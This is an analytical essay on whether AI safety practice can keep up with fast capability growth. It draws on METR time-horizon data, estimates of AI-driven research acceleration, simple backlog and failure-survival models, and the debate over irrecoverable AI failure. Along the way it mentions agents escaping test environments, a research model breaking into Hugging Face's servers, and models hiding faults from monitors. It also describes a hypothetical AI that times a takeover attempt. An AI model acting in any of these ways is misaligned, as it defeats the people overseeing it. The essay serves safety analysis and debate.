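Safety practice in AI would have to improve as it does in aviation, where a failure leads to a remedy that everyone adopts. If this takes longer than developers take to replace the system that failed, the remedy will come too late for that system, though it may still work on the new one if the fault is the same. The argument that AI progress is too fast for safety practice therefore requires both that systems change faster than people can find and adopt remedies, and that they change so much that old lessons no longer apply.

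Between GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, an average of one new model every eight weeks. Some repairs keep up with this pace. OpenAI released a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra only seven weeks after cancelling it. Other lessons take longer to spread. OpenAI published its warning about penalising a model's written reasoning in 2025, but in 2026 Google and Anthropic were still disclosing that they had done it by accident. Laws take even longer. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and OpenAI would release nine more models in that time at its 2026 pace.

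### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of AI's speed is METR's time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the agent's chance of success is

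*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A horizon of 27 hours measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people. It also does not mean the agent is reliable. If β were 1, an agent with that horizon would succeed four times in five on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99 times in 100 only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An employer would care a great deal about that difference. The agent's unreliability is less reassuring when the concern is accidents, because an agent that can break out of a test environment half the time may get to try again.

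*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months (METR, January 2026), or grew a little over threefold a year.

In January, METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

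The same proportional increase in AI time horizons may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

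METR's experience illustrates the speed argument. Measuring one model usually takes it at least one or two weeks, and in May 2026 it had no figures for GPT-5.5 or two other recent models. That month it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks had become too easy. It published results on longer tasks in November, so for about half a year the best-known tool for tracking AI could not reliably measure the most capable models.

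### Is progress itself speeding up?

Safety staff can plan around a steady doubling time, but the pace may keep rising if AI systems help to build their successors. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes the disagreement about this. Some observers expect AI research to become fully automated and progress to accelerate rapidly, while others see researchers' use of AI as a mundane extension of the software they already had.

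The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

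Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) still calls the central finding significant, and adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the acceleration is hard to see in released models and shows up only when internal models are considered too. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) If so, regulators and academics who study released models will be late to notice a change of pace.

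Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling a company's overall progress requires speeding up its researchers far more than twofold. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If the two contribute equally and only methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods depend on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of each. Tripling it with the same compute then takes nine times the work. Other assumptions widen the estimate to a range of four to nine, and Cotra raises it to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

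These figures depend on a very simple picture of research. But if Cotra is roughly right, anyone reviewing that research at an ordinary human pace now has several times as much to review.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in that month or Kavukcuoglu meant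 something looser than what the index measures. METR's lower estimate for all developers together would be consistent with Anthropic having sped up more than others.

The acceleration may be narrower than the headline figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares benchmark projections with what OpenAI and Google recorded when their own staff used AI. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

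Naam is probably right that ability on real work is much lower than the benchmarks imply. The evidence that this ability is growing slowly is weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On METR's curve with β equal to 1, that is nearly a threefold rise in the time horizon in seven months. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff may have been handing over different tasks by October. But safety practice would have trouble keeping up with even half that growth.

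### Capability and risk are different quantities

The FAA took about five years, until 2017, to certify the 737 MAX. At METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double almost 17 times in five years. On Barnett's figures, an airline passenger's risk has halved roughly every nine years, a period about 30 times as long as METR's doubling time. That ratio alone doesn't show that AI is moving 30 times too fast for safety practice.

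That conclusion doesn't follow, because one figure measures how quickly a risk fell and the other how quickly an ability grew. It is fairer to compare aviation's safety improvements with aviation's own growth. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, an increase of 5.6 percent a year. The risk of death per boarding fell by about 7 percent a year, so total deaths should have fallen by nearly 2 percent a year. If traffic had grown by 10 percent a year instead, deaths would have risen every year despite the same improvement in safety.

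Nobody can do this calculation for AI, because nobody knows the risk per task. The risk might even fall as models become more capable. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, seems much less likely to copy cheats than an earlier Claude model. A long review doesn't guarantee safety, since Boeing's flawed MCAS software passed five years of certification.

### A model of the backlog

A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose capability *C* grows at a steady rate *g*, new hazards appear in proportion to capability, at a rate *aC*, and safety practice removes a fixed share *r* of the known hazards each year. The backlog of unrepaired hazards, *H*, then changes at the rate

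d*H*/d*t* = *aC* − *rH*

In the long run, the backlog approaches *H* = *aC*/(*g* + *r*), a fixed multiple of capability, so it grows at the same rate *g* as capability, however large *r* is. Better practice makes the backlog smaller at any given time but does not stop it from growing.

Each case in the table starts with 100 hazards, and new hazards initially arrive at the same rate in every case. Capability grows tenfold a year, like METR's time horizons.

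| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice removes half the hazards every year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Practice removes half every three months | 590 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| Practice starts at half a year's pace and speeds up tenfold a year | 410 | 430 | 430 |
| Half removed every year, and new hazards do not increase with capability | 270 | 350 | 390 |

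Repairing hazards four times as fast (second row) cuts the backlog by about 41 percent. Tenfold annual growth in capability cancels that gain in less than three months. The backlog levels off only if repair capacity grows as fast as capability, or if hazards stop growing with capability.

Optimists would reject the assumption that hazards grow in step with capability. One good repair can remove a fault from every later AI system, and Pinker would expect a more intelligent system to understand its instructions better. Pessimists would say the model is too optimistic. In the model, people know about every hazard as soon as it exists, and faults are no harder to remove from stronger AI systems. All hazards also count equally, though a single irreversible failure could matter more than thousands of small ones.

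The growth rate is also open to dispute. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that there is no scale of AI ability on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. If time horizons grow tenfold each year, whatever makes AI dangerous might also grow tenfold, or it might grow by only a fixed amount. In the second case, the rate at which hazards arrive would rise by a fixed amount each year, and the backlog would grow far more slowly than in the table's first two rows.

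### Why adoption may be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed argument is based on the wrong measure. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, making products, and adoption, when people change how they work to use those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption depends on habits, organisations and laws, and it took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies. Factory owners had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because they first had to rebuild their factories around it and train workers differently.

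AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the newest methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to predict. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

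Caution can slow a technology's development, as it has with driverless cars. Better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving the software further. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, went through a similar cycle in a few hours. Driverless cars took more than 20 years because safety concerns limited how far each round could expand on the last. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce limits of this kind, and regulators can add new ones when a danger appears. After automated trading apparently contributed to a stock market crash in 2010, financial regulators introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

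Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, so how fast methods improve is not directly relevant. In the backlog model, this means hazards arrive in proportion to adoption. If dangerous uses grow by a fifth each year, safety capacity only has to grow at the same rate, which ordinary institutions can manage. They also consider exam and benchmark results poor guides to real usefulness, and Naam's figures have since given that claim more support.

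Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. That was before agents could finish day-long programming jobs. But the general point about hospitals and power stations does not depend on the survey, and it is a strong reason to doubt forecasts that AI will run everything within a year or two.

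### Risks that need no customers

Slow adoption gives little protection against an accident inside the company that builds the system. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. Neither Hugging Face nor any other organization had to adopt the model, and no regulator had to approve it, for it to get onto Hugging Face's servers.

AI companies are also the first users of their own models. They can use a new model on their own code and experiments as soon as they trust it enough, without the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in medicine. Adoption may therefore be quickest in the organisations with the most capable and least tested models.

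In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute stated that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. The institute is well placed to judge because it tests frontier models itself. Its statement does not cover every practice, or show that those that have fallen behind cannot catch up. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that slow adoption has already given institutions the time they need.

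Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is for governments to build resilience, meaning the rest of society's ability to withstand failures. On this view, a mistake in a laboratory does limited harm if its targets can defend themselves, and Hugging Face did stop the break-in on its own. But slow adoption affects defenders too. A water company that takes ten years to install new software will also take ten years to install better protection, while the agents that might get into its systems by mistake improve as fast as developers can invent new methods. Resilience works best for organisations like Hugging Face that keep up with the technology, and many organisations that people depend on don't keep up.

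### AI that does safety work

If AI creates hazards faster, it may also help remove them faster, which would put the world in the third row of the table. The most impressive example so far comes from formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Formal verification has historically been extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

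In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A proof of this kind covers every input within its bounds, not only the ones somebody tested.

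Proofs like these could make containment considerably stronger, because agents escape through faults in ordinary software and a proof can rule out whole classes of such faults. But each proof covers only a stated property under stated conditions. A proof that a library never crashes does not show that a company has configured its test environment correctly, and both Anthropic and OpenAI blamed their agents' escapes partly on operational mistakes. The proof also does not show what an agent will try to do. There is no exact specification of good behaviour for a neural network that a proof could check, so verification does not reduce misalignment.

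AI helps least with the parts of safety work that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to test for is central to safety practice, and success at it is slow or difficult to confirm. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. On this point, his scepticism about AI is a reason to doubt that AI will do the safety work in time.

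In the backlog model, a partial speed-up might not be enough. Suppose AI could instantly repair nine hazards in ten, and people had to deal with the rest at their old pace. The backlog would fall by 90 percent, but at tenfold annual growth it would return to its old size in a year. It would then consist entirely of hazards that AI cannot repair, and it would be growing as fast as before. That year would help if people used it to learn how to repair the remaining tenth, and METR reported in November that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

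The repairs also have to be checked. If people check them all, they become the bottleneck again. If another AI model checks them, it could miss the same faults as the model that made the repairs if the two share a blind spot. Formal proofs largely avoid this problem because a small, well-understood program can check them, but someone still has to judge whether they prove the property that matters.

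## Errors that leave no second attempt

People can learn from a mistake only if some of them survive it. After the 1974 TWA crash, other airlines and the government were still there to apply the lesson, and every field with a good safety record built it by learning from failures it survived. The most pessimistic critics think the worst AI accident would leave nobody to correct the fault.

### A problem with one attempt

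In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a serious error in building superintelligence would leave no second attempt. They mean AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, not any model that exists today. They think people could eventually learn to build it safely, but engineers can watch an AI system fail and correct it only while it is too weak to stop them. Once a system is strong enough to defeat humanity, a serious fault in its aims would be fatal. Adler's review of the book quotes its requirement for safety methods across the gap between these two stages: "They need to work after the gap, on the first try." Adler adds that a plan to spot trouble early and switch the system off doesn't avoid the difficulty, because that plan also has to work the first time.

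In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) explains that the book compares the problem with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Engineers cannot fully reproduce a Mars landing on Earth. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the lander's software mistook the jolt of its legs unfolding for touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. But NASA could try again, and in 2008 it landed a craft of closely related design.

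In a reactor, each generation of neutrons sets off the next. If each generation were 0.1 percent larger than the last and followed it by a thousandth of a second, the power would double in about 0.7 seconds. Operators have more time to react because roughly 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium fuel emerge seconds late, which stretches the doubling time to nearly a minute. If growth per generation exceeds that 0.65 percent threshold, the reaction no longer depends on the late neutrons, and nobody can react in time. Adler points out that nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI.

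In computer security, designers also face an intelligent opponent who looks for the one case they forgot. With a superintelligence, that opponent could be the system itself.

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, complains that the book describes failed probes and reactors but never the ones that worked. He has a point, since first attempts can succeed. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first try, after Apollo 9 had tested the lunar lander in Earth orbit and Apollo 10 had flown one to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt when they have a strong theory of what they are doing, but they think AI developers lack one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, takes a less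 extreme position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks there is still little evidence to rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme.

### Three claims in one argument

The argument combines three claims, and each can be true without the others:

- **A failure could be irrecoverable.** Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon for good, although people had seen the flocks shrinking for decades.
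- **It could come without smaller failures first.** Workers at a German chemical plant in Oppau used dynamite to loosen hardened fertiliser about 20,000 times. In 1921 the fertiliser itself exploded and killed more than 500 people. The industry survived and changed its methods.
- **Success on weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones.** Engineers had built suspension bridges with ever more slender decks before the one at Tacoma Narrows, in Washington state, collapsed in 1940. Its deck had been bouncing since it opened, and no person died.

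People can still avoid an irrecoverable failure if smaller failures come early enough to serve as warnings, or if methods that worked on weaker systems keep working. Kraus doubts that even a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily win, because intelligence is not the same as power and people can put obstacles in its way. For example, better security at AI companies would make it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere.

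### How many failures a field can afford

Suppose engineers in a field learn to work safely only after *N* serious failures, and each failure has a probability *q* of being irrecoverable. If the failures are independent, the probability that the field can recover from all of them is (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

| Chance that a failure is irrecoverable | 5 failures | 20 failures | 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
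| 0.1 percent | 99.5 percent | 98 percent | 90 percent |
| 1 percent | 95 percent | 82 percent | 37 percent |
| 5 percent | 77 percent | 36 percent | 0.6 percent |

Airlines have had well over 1,000 fatal crashes, but none could have ended aviation, let alone humanity, so *q*, the chance that a failure leaves no second attempt, was practically zero. If *q* had been 1 percent, equally diligent engineers would have had about a 0.004 percent chance of getting through 1,000 failures without an unrecoverable one.

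Optimists and pessimists disagree largely about *q*, the chance that a given failure is irrecoverable, which nobody has measured for AI. None of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue was irrecoverable, but by the 3/*n* rule we can conclude only that *q* is probably below 7 percent. At 7 percent, the chance of getting through 20 more failures without an irrecoverable one would be 23 percent. Optimists can fairly reply that *q* was zero for those agents because they were incapable of irreversible harm, but we couldn't infer from that what *q* will be for more capable agents.

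The two sides also disagree about whether failures are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that AI failures can never be irrecoverable, and an even chance that *q*, the probability that a given failure is irrecoverable, is 10 percent. The average *q* is 5 percent, but the chance of surviving 20 failures is 56 percent, compared with 36 percent if *q* were known to be 5 percent, because in half the cases there is no danger. People may also learn quickly from failures. If *q* starts at 5 percent and halves after each failure, the chance of surviving 20 is 90 percent.

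More capable systems could instead raise *q*. If it starts at 0.1 percent and rises by a quarter of its value with each failure, a field has a 97 percent chance of surviving the first ten failures and a 70 percent chance of surviving all 20. Although *q* never jumps suddenly, nearly all the danger comes in the last ten failures, after a record that would have looked reassuring.

### When engineers can't see what went wrong

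In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth agrees with the optimists that people will probably survive if engineers can try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth therefore looks for situations in which engineers can't see what goes wrong.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They can do this by fixing errors or by making the program fail silently, and over time customers run into more and more problems that the dashboard doesn't show. Wentworth thinks training a model on people's approval has the same effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. Google's accidental penalty on its model's written reasoning did something similar. Organisations have always hidden problems, and Wentworth's explanation for why humanity survived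 is that it was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology, which means *q* was tiny.

Engineers may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines an AI system that designs a cheap fusion generator for the home. It passes every test, but nobody thinks to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Harm may also take decades to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's brains, and no laboratory test could have shown the full effect of decades of exposure. There were early warnings, but warnings help only if people act on them. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, and health experts were worried about exhaust fumes, yet American drivers could buy leaded petrol until the 1990s.

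In 2025, Anthropic described a plan called "Bumpers" that relies heavily on repeated correction. Researchers look for signs of misalignment in a model, fix what they find, and repeat until they see no more. They keep monitoring the model in use and resume repairs if serious signs return. Anthropic expects this to take fairly few rounds if the plan works. But some repairs may hide a fault instead of removing it. Suppose a model has ten faults, and each repair has an 80 percent chance of removing the fault and a 20 percent chance of hiding it. The warning signs will all disappear, but there is an 89 percent chance that at least one fault remains.

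### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but denies that they can't learn from failures before then. He argues that researchers can build small models that show the faults they fear, including deception, and test remedies on them. Anthropic's experiment with a planted secret aim is an example. Companies also keep training their systems as they become more capable, so safety methods never have to handle one enormous jump in capability. And training favours models that do impressive work, so a model that concealed its abilities would do badly. People should therefore see AI systems do slightly less impressive things before any system can do something catastrophic.

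Christiano concedes, however, that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so they may not be forced to solve it until it is too late. He also concedes that an AI takeover could be abrupt and leave people little chance to resist. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science. If so, safety culture matters more, because only an organisation that actively looks for problems will do experiments that its products don't require.

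Barak also expects progress to be gradual, with accidents growing in size well before any could kill everyone, and defenders' AI improving in the meantime. If people fail, it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all". Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilient institutions supports this view, because resilience lowers *q*. Reducing *q* from 5 to 2.5 percent raises the chance of surviving 20 failures from 36 to 60 percent. Learning the same lessons from ten failures instead of 20 does almost as much. The security expert Bruce Schneier is less hopeful about resilience. In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, he argues that attacks develop faster than defenses, and that a society which only reacts to attacks is in fatal trouble once a single one could destroy the species.

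Yudkowsky replied to Barak that gradual progress doesn't solve the problem, because it still leads from a stage where people can observe their failures to one where "failure kills the observer", and a method has to work at both stages.

A reader of Barak's essay gave the example of an AI system whose chance of seizing control rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try only when it estimates that chance at 23 percent. Nobody sees anything wrong for 22 days. If a cautious company tricked the system into overestimating its chance by five points, the system would try on day 18, when its real chance was 18 percent. The company would probably win and learn a great deal. But if the system waits until its estimate reaches 99 percent, the same trick makes it try at 94 percent, and the company almost certainly loses.

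Barak objected that this assumes a single system that cares only about taking over, whereas several companies would be running many copies, and some would act too early and get caught. This is a good answer if the copies differ in judgment. But copies of one model may all wait for the same moment, much as Fukushima's generators failed in the same flood.

### Could any evidence change the pessimists' minds?

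Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, thinks the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". In *More Was Possible*, she notes that Yudkowsky's conclusions have hardly changed since the 2000s, when he expected programmers to write advanced AI by hand, even though companies now train neural networks that nobody fully understands. Barak similarly complains that no success with today's models could count against the argument, since all of it would come from before the gap. The objection has force, because pessimists often cite bad behaviour in weak models, which can't be much evidence about superintelligence if good behaviour in those models is almost none.

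Collier also argues that people get only "one shot" if AI abilities jump suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their argument needs a sudden jump. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal of the review, Collier withdrew the most extreme version of the charge but still held that the book's scenario makes no sense without a radical break between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. Kraus agrees that the book doesn't establish such a break, and thinks developers could keep improving safety step by step without one.

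Yudkowsky's point about the observer still holds despite this criticism, because a threshold can matter even if a system approaches it slowly. But to justify their near-certainty, he and Soares also need safety methods to fail when systems cross the threshold, which is a prediction about how AI systems generalise. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page on their website, gives their reason, which is that friendly behaviour learned in training may not last once a system has invented new technology and created new options for itself. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is nearly inevitable.

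One commenter on Barak's essay who shares these worries said their expectations would change if models almost never failed at safety tasks within their abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes fails to mention a missing file, so it doesn't meet that standard, but developers can measure their progress towards it.

### What the small failures of 2026 show

The events of 2026 favour the gradual view. Small failures came first and changed what companies do, as OpenAI's monitoring shows. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* adds a case in which an AI system hacked an Australian government healthcare website. Bhardwaj warns that a later incident could shut down a power grid or a city's water supply. That would be a disaster, but the rest of society could survive and study it.

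Parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's illustrative story, which they never offered as a forecast, have also aged badly. Their fictional model, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem. Its makers do no real safety testing, and governments have no meaningful AI rules. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic in 2025. AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but by then companies had paused training over much smaller incidents, and several governments had passed laws.

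The incidents are weaker evidence about the danger the book describes, because the book never predicted that weak systems would behave well. Suppose small failures by now were 95 percent likely under the gradual view and 70 percent likely under the pessimistic view. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now be only 58 percent confident in the gradual view.

The public record also contains only failures that somebody noticed, so a system that could recognise tests and hide its faults from monitors would add nothing to it. Catching a model that had hidden a serious fault and had a real chance of going undetected would be more informative.

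### Warnings that came to nothing

Some optimists instead cite the history of false alarms about technology. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen traced fear of AI back to the myth of Prometheus, who was punished for giving people fire. In a public debate the same year, Yann LeCun pointed out that Socrates expected writing to ruin people's memories, and that people once thought train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The argument is that if people usually exaggerate the dangers of new technology, they are probably exaggerating the dangers of AI.

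This argument suffers from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that got through some selection. Fire, writing and trains are on the list because people still use them and the warnings now look silly. The list leaves out airships, although people who called them too dangerous for mass transport were right. It also leaves out asbestos, which a British factory inspector identified as a health hazard in 1898, a century before Britain banned it. A fair count would include every serious warning, whether or not it came true. Critics of AI have to follow the same rule, because citing only airships and asbestos would be just as selective.

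For human extinction, the bias is complete, because nobody would be around to record a correct warning. Any list of past warnings will therefore contain only false ones. *On AI Doom*, a blog essay, accepts that if every generation had made well-reasoned predictions of its own destruction, people would be right to discount the latest. But it argues that scientifically serious fears of extinction began only with nuclear weapons, which leaves very few cases to generalise from.

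Even a reliable count showing that nine in ten serious warnings were false might not be reassuring if the tenth concerned everyone's lives. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that with stakes this high, people need very strong evidence before they conclude there is nothing to worry about. He also notes that lawmakers keep closing loopholes after companies have exploited them, and doubts that they would get many chances to do so with a superintelligence.

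During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Anders Sandberg's *Don't Worry* describes how old the underlying fear was and points to the 1946 Los Alamos report that dealt with it. In that report, physicists calculated how fast burning air would gain and lose energy, and found that the reaction would die out. This was a better response than appealing to earlier false alarms, but AI developers have no comparable calculation for a superintelligence.

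A calculation can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because one form of lithium in the bomb reacted in a way they had overlooked. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The scientists corrected their figures for later tests. They could not have done so after an equally large mistake about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.
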